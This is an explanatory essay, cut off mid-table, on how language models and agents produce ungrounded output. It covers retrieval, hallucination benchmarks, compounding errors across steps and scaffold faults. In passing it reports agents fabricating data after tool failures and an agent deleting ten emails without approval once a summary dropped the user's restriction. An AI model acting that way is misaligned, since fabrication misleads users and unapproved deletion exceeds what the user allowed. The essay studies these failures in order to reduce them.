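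The repair also covered only one kind of gap. After Roig told DeepSeek what to do about a missing company, most of its remaining failures involved a missing order status, which the instruction hadn't mentioned. A developer can keep adding such rules, but only for gaps that someone has already noticed.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through a run and left the earlier actions, the current situation and the available actions in place. Agents could still continue acting, and some did so after acknowledging that they had no task. The earlier actions may have suggested a next step.

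Liu, Zhu and colleagues put more of the blame on the user's side. They argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap in conversations, because an ambiguous message lacks the information the model needs. This is true of the first message in the snowball problem, since no model could know how many snowballs will melt. But the model could wait, and by the last message it has all the information. The researchers' own remedy also suggests that the conversation contains what the model needs, because when a second model rewrites it as one clear request, GPT-5.2's score rises from 48.5% to 72.6%.

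Training can also reduce the problem without any change to the user's messages. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B to wait for the full instruction before answering. Its score on instructions given in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) also reports large gains from training that rewards a model for abstaining when it can't yet answer.

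Prompting has helped less when the model doesn't detect that information is missing. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) tested two programs that search for better prompts. On incomplete medical questions and incomplete programming tasks, models almost never detected the gap, and the optimised prompts barely improved their results. An instruction to write "not stated" would probably fail too, because the model has to detect that the dose is missing before it can follow the instruction.

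## Retrieval: what sources fix and what they leave

Rewriting a prompt can get the assistant to admit that it doesn't know a dose, but the pipeline needs a source to supply one. In the usual arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up material and adds it to the context before the model answers. In the simplest version, the scaffold runs one search on the user's question and pastes in the results. An agent instead writes its own queries and can search again if the results are poor.

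In both versions the pipeline forms a query, finds documents, selects passages, reads them, writes a claim and attaches a citation. A mistake at any stage can reach the pharmacist, but different stages produce quite different errors.

### From query to citation

The query may leave out a detail from the question. If the assistant searches for the antibiotic's name and "adult dose", the top result may be a page for patients with healthy kidneys, and the assistant will report 500 mg twice a day for adults. A good query can also return the wrong document, such as another country's guideline or an outdated edition. These errors are hard to catch because the cited page does give the dose that the assistant reported. The pharmacist would see the same dose after clicking the link, and HALLUHARD's judge would also pass the sentence.

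Software often puts only selected blocks of a long guideline into the context, as HALLUHARD's judge does with web pages. This can separate a table's rows from their headings. Suppose the heading "once a day" falls at the end of one block and the row for severe kidney disease at the start of the next. If only the second block is kept, the model may copy "250 mg" from the row and guess "twice a day" because that is the usual schedule.

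Even with the whole table in the context, the model can read the wrong row or fail to combine two facts, for instance when the table lists doses by stage of kidney disease and a footnote defines the stages. When it writes the claim, it may turn "consider 250 mg once a day" into "the guideline requires 250 mg once a day", or add a seven-day course that the guideline never mentions. It may also cite the wrong document when several are open, or put one link after three claims when the source supports only the last. A pharmacist who opens the cited source and reads far enough would find any of these errors.

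### HALLUHARD with and without search

Fan and colleagues ran two models on HalluHard with web search switched on and off. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. In the sample conversation on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, the user asks what it means for a language model to hallucinate, then for a simple benchmark, and then how to test open-ended answers. The follow-ups push the tested model towards finer detail, and it may also repeat its earlier mistakes.

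The questions are deliberately hard. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the other half from papers with more than 1,000. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored 100 of the 250 questions in each of the three non-programming subjects. The hallucination rates in the table are per claim, except in programming, where they are per response. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning enabled.

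| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Both models improved most in research and medicine. The rate rose for Opus in programming and for GPT-5.2 in law, but these rises are small enough to be due to chance.

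For the research questions, there are separate figures for the two kinds of failure. Opus's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content failures only fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. These categories overlap, but subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

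| Research claims | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failure | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Real source, unsupported content | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Passed both checks | 16.0% | 70.4% | 24.7% | 47.4% |

Search left the middle row almost unchanged for GPT-5.2, but it still helped with content. Many more claims had a real source, and the share of those claims that the source did not support fell from about 66% to 49%. For Opus, that share fell from about 74% to 24%.

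Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles and function names appear all over the web, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. A model can therefore find out that a paper exists much more easily than what it contains. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

Claude also cited far more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. This probably explains part of the gap between the models, so the gap doesn't only reflect how well each one reads. GPT-5.2 may have done worse partly because it chose the kind of source a researcher would want and then couldn't open it. Both models are about a year old, and a tool that opens PDFs could prevent some of these failures without any change to the model.

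### Easier questions

Search nearly solves the problem of factual errors on questions with well-documented answers. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room to improve.

OpenAI's tests from 2025 show a similar pattern for longer answers. One test, FActScore, asks for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages and checks each claim. Without browsing, seven models had hallucination rates of 3.7% to 37.7% on this test (OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). With browsing, five models had rates of 1.0% to 5.7% (the matching chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*), so the worst model with browsing did only slightly worse than the best one without it.

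These results are consistent with HALLUHARD. A search for a public figure's birthplace often returns a page with the answer in its first lines. But a search for the limitations of a little-known paper may return only its title and abstract, and the model still has to write something about the limitations.

### Legal research tools

Law firms were among the first to pay for retrieval as a remedy for invented citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search the companies' own legal databases. They asked more than 200 questions and counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, which was better than GPT-4 without a legal database but well short of the vendors' "hallucination-free" marketing.

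In one example, the researchers asked a tool what standard the US Constitution sets for abortion regulations. It gave the "undue burden" test from a 1992 decision, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The 1992 decision does set out that test, so a lawyer who checked only the citation would have found nothing wrong. The answer was grounded in a real judgment but was false because it didn't account for the later one.

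The study shows how these products performed in 2024, not how they perform now. Its rates also aren't comparable with those in HALLUHARD's law section. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from the study, but they counted single claims, while Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers.

### Sufficient context

When a pipeline with search gives a wrong answer, the search may have found too little, or the model may have misused the results. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to distinguish the two. A context is sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. This test doesn't require the correct answer, so a pipeline can apply it during a run.

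Sufficiency is a stricter test than relevance. In one of their examples, the question is what country Ali lives in, and the context contains the sentence "Ali lives in Paris." That is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient. For the pharmacist, the summary page that recommends a lower dose in severe kidney disease is relevant but insufficient, because it gives no number. A context with contradictory information is also insufficient unless something in it settles the contradiction.

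To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each pair of question and context. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. They then used it to label about 1,450 questions from three datasets. One of these has questions that require the model to combine two to four facts. In that dataset, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient, even though the dataset supplies the passages.

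Adding documents made the models more accurate overall, but it also made them abstain less:

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that any material in the context, whether or not it answers the question, may make a model more confident. The Gemini figure is weak evidence for this, because a model that declines every question without documents may be reacting to the missing documents rather than to doubt about the answer. GPT-4o hardly changed, so the effect varies a great deal between models. All three models are now old.

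Partial evidence could still plausibly lead to a confident error. The summary page leaves the model only a number to fill in. Without the page, the model would have had much less information and might have abstained.

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard correct answers, because models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from the model's training. In other cases, the model combined a fact from the context with one it remembered. For example, one question asks what role an actress in a certain film played on *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses, but the model has to remember the role. Other correct answers were lucky guesses, as on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. A hospital should reject lucky guesses, though a trivia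 app could accept all these kinds of answers.

Joren and colleagues therefore built a filter that combines the sufficiency label with the language model's own estimate that its answer is right. A small statistical model uses both to predict whether the answer is wrong, and the pipeline withholds any answer whose predicted risk is above a chosen limit. Among the remaining answers, the share that was correct rose by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model and dataset. In one case, using the sufficiency label was no better than using the model's confidence alone. A hospital can set a strict limit and a trivia app a loose one without retraining anything. When the researchers instead trained models to answer "I don't know", the models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

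Models also made errors when the context contained enough information to answer, and better search could not have prevented these. In such cases, models usually gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained. Some errors were failures to combine facts or do arithmetic. Others may not have been the model's fault, since the document sometimes disagreed with the dataset's answer key. In many cases, the researchers couldn't identify the cause.

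### When a document and the model's memory disagree

A sufficient context can contain a wrong answer even when the model learned the right one in training. The context can also be right when what the model learned is wrong. Suppose the dose in the guideline changed this year from 250 mg twice a day to 250 mg once a day. The model may have seen the old dose on hundreds of pages during training, and it now has one page with the new dose. If it writes the old dose and links to the new guideline, the result is a content failure that could harm a patient.

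An instruction to always follow the document would prevent that error, but it would also make the model copy a misprint that it could have recognised. An instruction to trust its own knowledge would let the model correct the misprint but would not prevent the original error.

Researchers usually study such conflicts by altering documents. Joren and colleagues cite work in which experimenters replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, or had a language model write a new passage supporting the wrong name. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) took documents on several subjects, including drug doses, and changed the correct values by small or large amounts. Six models of that period, including GPT-4o, replaced a correct answer with the altered one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered value was far from the truth, and more often when their confidence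 in the original answer was low.

This is mostly sensible, since a document is usually a better guide than a half-remembered fact. But in medicine, even small errors can be dangerous. A dose a hundred times too high looks absurd, but double the correct dose could easily be right for a different patient or drug.

The experiments also force the model to choose one value, whereas a real assistant could report both: "This guideline gives 250 mg twice a day, but other sources give once a day, so check before dispensing." The disagreement is also a good reason for an agent to search again. If the second search finds this year's revision notice, the pharmacist gets an explanation along with the dose.

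### Better search or better reading

The simplest way to find out whether search or reading caused an error is to give the model the right document. If an assistant that gave the wrong drug dose gets it right once someone pastes the dosing table into its context, the original failure was in the search or in the selection of passages. If it still gets the dose wrong, better search won't fix the error.

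Some benchmarks supply the source text and test only how a model uses it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes two made by Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software. They measure how faithfully a model keeps to the text when it summarises it, answers questions about it or turns data into prose. Errors on these tests can't come from a poor search, but a good score doesn't show that the model would have found the text itself.

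Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tests a harder kind of reading, in which the model should report that something isn't there. The questions ask about a metric missing from the target document, and the surrounding text fills the beginning, middle or end of the model's context window. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence on 98.1% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but its entry is marked "agentic", so it may have searched the text with tools while the others had to read it in one pass. With only 204 questions, small differences near the top mean little, but the gap between 98% and 81% is too large to be chance. It shows that some recent models still invented evidence fairly often when they had the whole document.

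Better search can therefore fix the citation to a guideline that doesn't exist, the superseded edition, the page for the wrong patient and the missing table. HALLUHARD suggests that search has already removed most failures of the first kind. It has done less about the misread row, the invented detail and the overstated recommendation, because these can occur even with the right page in the context. Fixing those requires a model that reads more carefully, or a separate check of each sentence against its source.

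Sometimes the guideline has no dose for the patient because nobody has tested the drug in people with that disease. A better search engine will return more pages about the drug, the disease and similar patients, but none will contain the answer. The model can still use them to make a guess sound well supported. It should instead stop searching and tell the pharmacist that no recommended dose exists.

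## How errors grow and spread across steps

The pharmacist's assistant needs only a few steps to find a dose, but an agent that reviews a set of contracts may take hundreds, and it can go wrong at any of them. How quickly the risk grows depends on whether the agent detects its mistakes and on how each mistake affects later steps.

### Multiplying the steps

In the simplest model, each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p and the agent never repairs an error, so the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. The probability of success falls to one half after n = ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999.

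Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this model, usually cited as a reason for pessimism about long tasks, also shows how much small gains in accuracy can help. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. They use the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy stays constant and that errors are not corrected.

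The formula is also easy to fit to a disappointing result. In *Less Is More* (2026), an agent answering questions about program code was right 25.0% of the time, against 58.3% for another approach using the same model. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and the paper notes that 90% accuracy per step would leave about 59% success. Even if the agent had also shared the other approach's failures, it should have scored about 34%. A lower per-step accuracy would fit better, but some value will fit any result. The paper acknowledges that it didn't isolate the effect of compounding errors. The agent's failures included aimless exploration and misreporting a correct tool result, which don't fit the formula's assumption that each step carries an equal, independent risk of error.

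Real errors also tend to cluster. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when their failures are independent and 90% of the time when they always fail together. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that when errors are positively associated, the probability of an error-free chain is at least the product of the steps' success rates.

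When one error makes the next likelier, the average error rate understates the chance of a perfect run, because a perfect run has no first error to set off the others. Suppose an agent errs 1% of the time after a correct step and 50% of the time after a wrong one. It has about a 61% chance of completing 50 steps perfectly. Its average error rate over all steps is about 2%, which would predict less than 40% if errors were independent. After a first mistake, however, this clustering makes it harder for the agent to recover.

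### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier mistakes cause new ones. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the conversation went on. This decline came from new mistakes, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

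Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a series of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another wrong sum.

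Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may explain why. Reasoning may not protect an agent writing a report in the same way, because the agent has to use the results of its earlier steps.

Models without reasoning did better when shown only the most recent turns, but this works because the task needs only the latest total. Telling models to recheck their previous total was less successful. The Gemma models improved at first and then ran out of context, while the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the recheck.

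The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. But an agent that keeps failing in the same way may be unable to do the task.

Fan and colleagues use self-conditioning to explain why hallucination rates on HALLUHARD rise in later turns for law, research and medicine. On the research questions, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, and DeepSeek's reasoning model repeated 16 of 433. With reasoning, the share fell from 20.5% to 12.5% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 5.4% to 9.4% for GPT-5.

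These figures show that false references persist, and a user who sees one twice may trust it more. They don't show that one false reference causes a different one. A model may also cite a paper again because the follow-up question is about it, and there is no matching figure for how often correct references reappear. The rise in hallucination rates in later turns may partly reflect harder questions, since the follow-ups ask for finer detail. In programming, where later questions tended to become narrower, hallucination rates fell.

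### Noticing and repairing an error

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorts 6,967 mistakes from long agent runs into 78 categories. After its first mistake, an agent recovered in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the mistake. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong. Task difficulty probably explains some of this increase, because a hard task produces many errors whether or not one causes another. The adding experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose how many errors to put in each invented history.

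Recovery depends heavily on feedback from outside the model. The same study found that programming agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them. Agents operating a computer noticed more often that something was wrong, but stayed stuck without such feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, similarly concludes that self-correction without an outside signal doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. In the pharmacist's case, a wrong dose doesn't produce an error message, which makes recovery harder.

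Some estimates of recovery are higher. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looks at pairs of errors in which the agent had already recovered from the earlier one. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type and from 47.5% when the types differed. The difference may arise because an agent can reuse a repair that worked before. The pairs exclude every run in which the agent never recovered from an error, which raises these rates relative to the 30.5%.

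*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that runs with an early first error nearly always failed. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household, only 2.9% of such runs succeeded in one set of tests and 5.6% in another. Here too, an early error may be a sign of a hard task as well as a cause of failure.

The scaffold could delete old mistakes from the context if they are harmful, but this would also discard the information about what went wrong. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes this drawback in a study of small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. The mistake may also have changed something outside the context, a problem that *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) studies. Suppose the pharmacist's assistant saves a draft with the wrong dose, and the scaffold then removes that step from the context but leaves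 the draft. When the assistant opens the draft later, it will find the wrong dose and no record of the error.

### Where to put the checks

An error can become harder to recognise as it moves through a pipeline. Suppose an assistant misreads a guideline's table as one 250 mg tablet twice a day instead of once, and a later step calculates that the patient needs 14 tablets for a week. The guideline doesn't mention 14 tablets, so a checker would have to work back to the daily dose to discover that the patient needs seven.

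*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied how errors grow and spread in a pipeline of four agents that writes financial reports. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns them into prose, and a Reviewer checks whether the report is consistent. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text. Every agent does its job, but none after the Researcher can look anything up, and the trouble comes from this rather than from poor coordination.

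They describe an error passing through four states: a raw fact, a derived figure, a narrative claim and an "invisible" error that the Reviewer has approved. In their example, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when it was $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the Writer attributes the rise to "significant cost headwinds", and the Reviewer praises the analysis.

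To measure the process, Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers in the Researcher's output across 140 questions, changing most of them by 15% to 40%. GPT-4o, without access to the correct figures, flagged 72.0% of the altered numbers in the Researcher's text but only 50.9% in the final report. Some of that decline may be harmless, because the percentages are out of all 346 numbers, and a number that a later agent left out could count as undetected.

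In another experiment, Singh and Pawar placed a software check at each of the three handoffs. It compared the numbers with reference values and passed corrections to the next agent. The checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the altered numbers, so 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% escaped. Singh and Pawar treat the process as a Markov chain, in which an error's chance of escaping depends only on its current state. Under that assumption, the three escape rates can be multiplied, so about 11% of errors should escape every check.

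The three checks together missed 23.1% of the errors, more than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. The multiplication assumes that the second check catches about half of what the first one missed, but the checks mostly flagged the same numbers. The first check alone caught 75.4%, and all three together caught 76.9%. If a number is written in a form that the software can't match at one handoff, the software often can't match it at the next one either.

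By the third handoff, most of the altered numbers were no longer in the text, so the 89.3% doesn't necessarily mean that errors are almost impossible to catch once they are in prose. The last column below assumes that a check can flag only a number that is still in the text.

| Check | Altered numbers still present | Altered numbers flagged | Flagged share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
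| Analyst to Writer | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

By this measure, errors did become harder to catch in the Writer's prose, but hardly any harder in the Analyst's calculations.

Survival is the share of altered numbers still in the final report. It was 60.7% with no checks, 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with a check at every handoff. Survival can be lower than escape if a later agent drops a number that no check flagged, or higher if a later agent ignores a correction and keeps a number that a check flagged.

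Placement is only part of the reason for the fall from 58.4% to 16.2%. The final check could flag a wrong number, but no agent came after it to correct it. A fairer test would send the report back to the Writer with the corrections attached. The checks also had reference values, whereas a pipeline in real use would have to find the right figures in the filings.

Checking early still makes sense, because a figure copied from a filing is easy to compare with the filing, and the first check caught nearly all the errors that the checks found. But in 87 of the 266 cases that the checks caught, the wrong number was removed and the right one didn't replace it. The reports also scored lower for internal consistency, averaging 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the pipeline with one check at the end. That score doesn't measure accuracy, and the share of reports free of altered numbers rose from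 20.0% to 68.6%.

### When later agents remove errors

Even without checks, about 39% of the altered numbers had disappeared by the final report. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of fading directly by running 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version.

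Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how poorly its claims matched reference facts, so the score is not the share of false claims. In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of tracked claims were corrected, 19.4% became less wrong, 11.4% disappeared, 21.3% stayed the same and 7.3% got worse.

Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, which would be unexpected if the agents were mainly correcting errors. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute the drop to lost detail. In 3.8% of cases, an agent distorted or removed a correct claim.

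Another weakness of the main comparison is that, judging by the published averages, GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B always came last in the longer chains. Llama may simply score better on this measure, wherever it comes in the chain. In a separate test that varied the order, GPT-5.3's score improved from about 0.418 when it went first to 0.326 or 0.338 when it came last and had other answers to work from. This improvement was smaller than the headline figures suggest.

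A chain of agents can repair an error if a later agent has the knowledge or the document to recognise it, which explains much of the contrast between the two pipelines. A model that knows how photosynthesis works can correct an earlier agent from memory, and it can still see the original question. The Analyst, however, cannot know Boeing's costs, and a figure that is 13% too high looks reasonable.

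### Chance departures from the usual path

The same model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, argues that many such failures happen because the agent drifts by chance from the usual way of doing the task. The data come from the Toolathlon benchmark, where 22 models tried 108 office and programming tasks three times each. In 22.5% of the model-task pairs, the model had both successes and failures, and Lee could analyse 488 of these pairs. Because Lee compared runs of the same model on the same task, differences in model ability or task difficulty cannot explain why some runs failed and others succeeded.

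The "usual path" is the unordered set of tools that each appear in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with that set, divided by the number of different tools in the two combined. For example, if the usual path is search, open and save, and a run uses search, open and calculate, they share two tools out of four, so adherence is 0.5.

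Adherence averaged 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size is associated with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. The gap was close to zero through the first half of a run and became clear only near the end. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too.

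Lee concludes that chance departures cause failure and build on one another. The comparison shows that success on these tasks depends partly on chance, but not that the departures caused the failures. Chance affects everything in a run, including whether the agent misreads a file, and an agent that has done so may then try unusual tools because its work is going badly. The departure would then be a symptom of the earlier mistake, and the gap between good and bad runs would still appear late, as it did. Lee acknowledges that something else in a run could affect both adherence and success.

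Adherence may also partly measure whether the agent finished. In one of Lee's examples, the usual set has three tools, which fetch data, write a file and declare the task done. The failed run never wrote the file, so its adherence was low partly because it had failed. The clustering of unusual calls is also weak evidence, because an agent that opens an unfamiliar tool will often use it several times in a row.

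Tool names also don't reveal many of the mistakes that matter for ungrounded outputs. The pharmacist's assistant uses the same tool to open the right guideline and the wrong one, so its adherence would be the same either way. This may be why Lee finds no early difference between good and bad runs, while early errors in ALFWorld so often made the run fail.

Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tried this, and a monitor couldn't detect when a run was three-quarters finished. A restart might also help even if departures from the usual tools don't cause failure, because it gives the model another chance at a task it can sometimes do. Lee proposes a better test, which is to copy a run partway through, steer one copy back towards the usual tools and leave the other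 alone. If departures cause failure, the steered copies should succeed more often.

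## Errors produced by the scaffold

An agent can fail on one run and succeed on the next by chance, but a fault in the scaffold tends to produce the same failure repeatedly because the model works only from what the scaffold gives it. The model may continue sensibly from a tool description, search result or summary that is wrong or incomplete.

### Describing tools

A model's only information about a tool comes from the tool's description and results. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) describes an agent that queries company data at the firm Funnel, where both were unclear. Funnel randomly assigned each new task to Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights. GLM was faster per call (7.8 seconds to Opus's 18.1), but it made more tool calls per task (19 to 11) and took 14% longer overall.

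In two runs, GLM executed the same successful query 113 and 254 times. In one of them, the tool returned only a 20-row preview, and the model reran the query to get the rest. Rerunning it once or twice was reasonable, because the query was valid and returned a success message but too few rows. By the tenth identical result, there was good evidence that rerunning it wouldn't work. A model that treated the preview as the complete result might have done more harm, because it could have reported the sum of 20 rows as the company's total.

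Some of the agent's saved instructions also named tables and fields that didn't exist. Opus overcame most of these faults, which may be why nobody had fixed them. Catovic concludes that "agent harnesses matter as much as model intelligence", but the test varied only the model, so it can't show which matters more. Catovic's recommended repairs are still sensible. They include labelling previews as previews, explaining how to get the remaining rows, and checking saved instructions against the real database. Catovic reports that GLM now works well, but gives no figures.

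### Returning tool output

Tools often return more text than the scaffold is designed to put in the context. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal (2026) studied an agent that uses records from the Linux operating system to find the causes of faults. Its scaffold cut off 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length, which broke the format of every shortened result and deleted whatever was near the end. If such a cut leaves only five of six possible causes, a model can reason correctly about those five and still name the wrong one. The agent's accuracy closely followed the pattern of data loss, but Sehgal's experiments didn't settle whether the loss caused the errors. Two of the seven agent frameworks Sehgal surveyed cut results in the same way.

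The scaffold can instead save the full output to a file and let the agent look up the parts it wants, but the agent may still not use the right line. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared this method with pasting in the report, using 158 multiple-choice questions about a chemistry simulator whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. Agents given a table of contents computed the correct value about as often as agents given the pasted report, but they gave it as their answer less often.

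Tools also fail outright. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested models on 1,024 items covering eight types of failure. Whether a model made up a value depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the call as failed, and hardly at all on the subject or the question. Some models read missing data as zero, much as Granite did when its database query matched nothing. The most effective prompts gave the model a named alternative to answering, like "not stated" in the pharmacist's case.

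*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Agents mostly made things up after receiving partial data, and mostly reported the failure honestly after a plain refusal such as "permission denied". Agents that retried a faulty call at least three times fabricated an answer in only 7.0% of cases and admitted failure in 82.2%. This is evidence against the idea that agents fabricate because they have run out of options after repeated failures. But an agent that retries has usually noticed a problem already, so forcing every agent to retry might achieve little. Stating the problem in the result itself, for example "showing 20 of 4,312 rows", would probably help more. The scaffold often has this information when it cuts the text.

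### Trimming a long context

Most scaffolds compact a long context by having the model summarise it. Later steps never receive what the summary leaves out (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of this process in one scaffold on three kinds of long task: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models.

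Compacting the context earlier and more often did not measurably change the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run. They could manage without the lost text because their work was in files, which they could read again.

In the program-rebuilding tasks, the first message told the agent not to copy the original program, not to use the internet and to write an original implementation. These rules had no backup. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

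*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a summary dropped a user's restriction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The model had only this summary, so deletion was the obvious next step. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

Permission to abstain is the same kind of instruction. If a summary keeps "find the dose" but drops "reply 'not stated' if no document gives it", the pharmacist's assistant will probably guess more often, though neither study measured invented facts. A scaffold could reduce this risk by storing the user's rules separately and adding them back after every summary.

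The best way to trim may also depend on the model. When Salle and colleagues removed the model's earlier reasoning before the summary, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall. The comparison used only three papers, with two runs each, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

### Dividing work among agents

A scaffold can also split a task among several agents, each with its own context. Each agent then sees its own part of the work and whatever messages the others send. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

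- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and the scaffold joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrating agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with one another.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange messages directly.

They tested up to nine models on six benchmarks, for 260 configurations in total, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget for every arrangement. The table gives average success rates for three of the arrangements.

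| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
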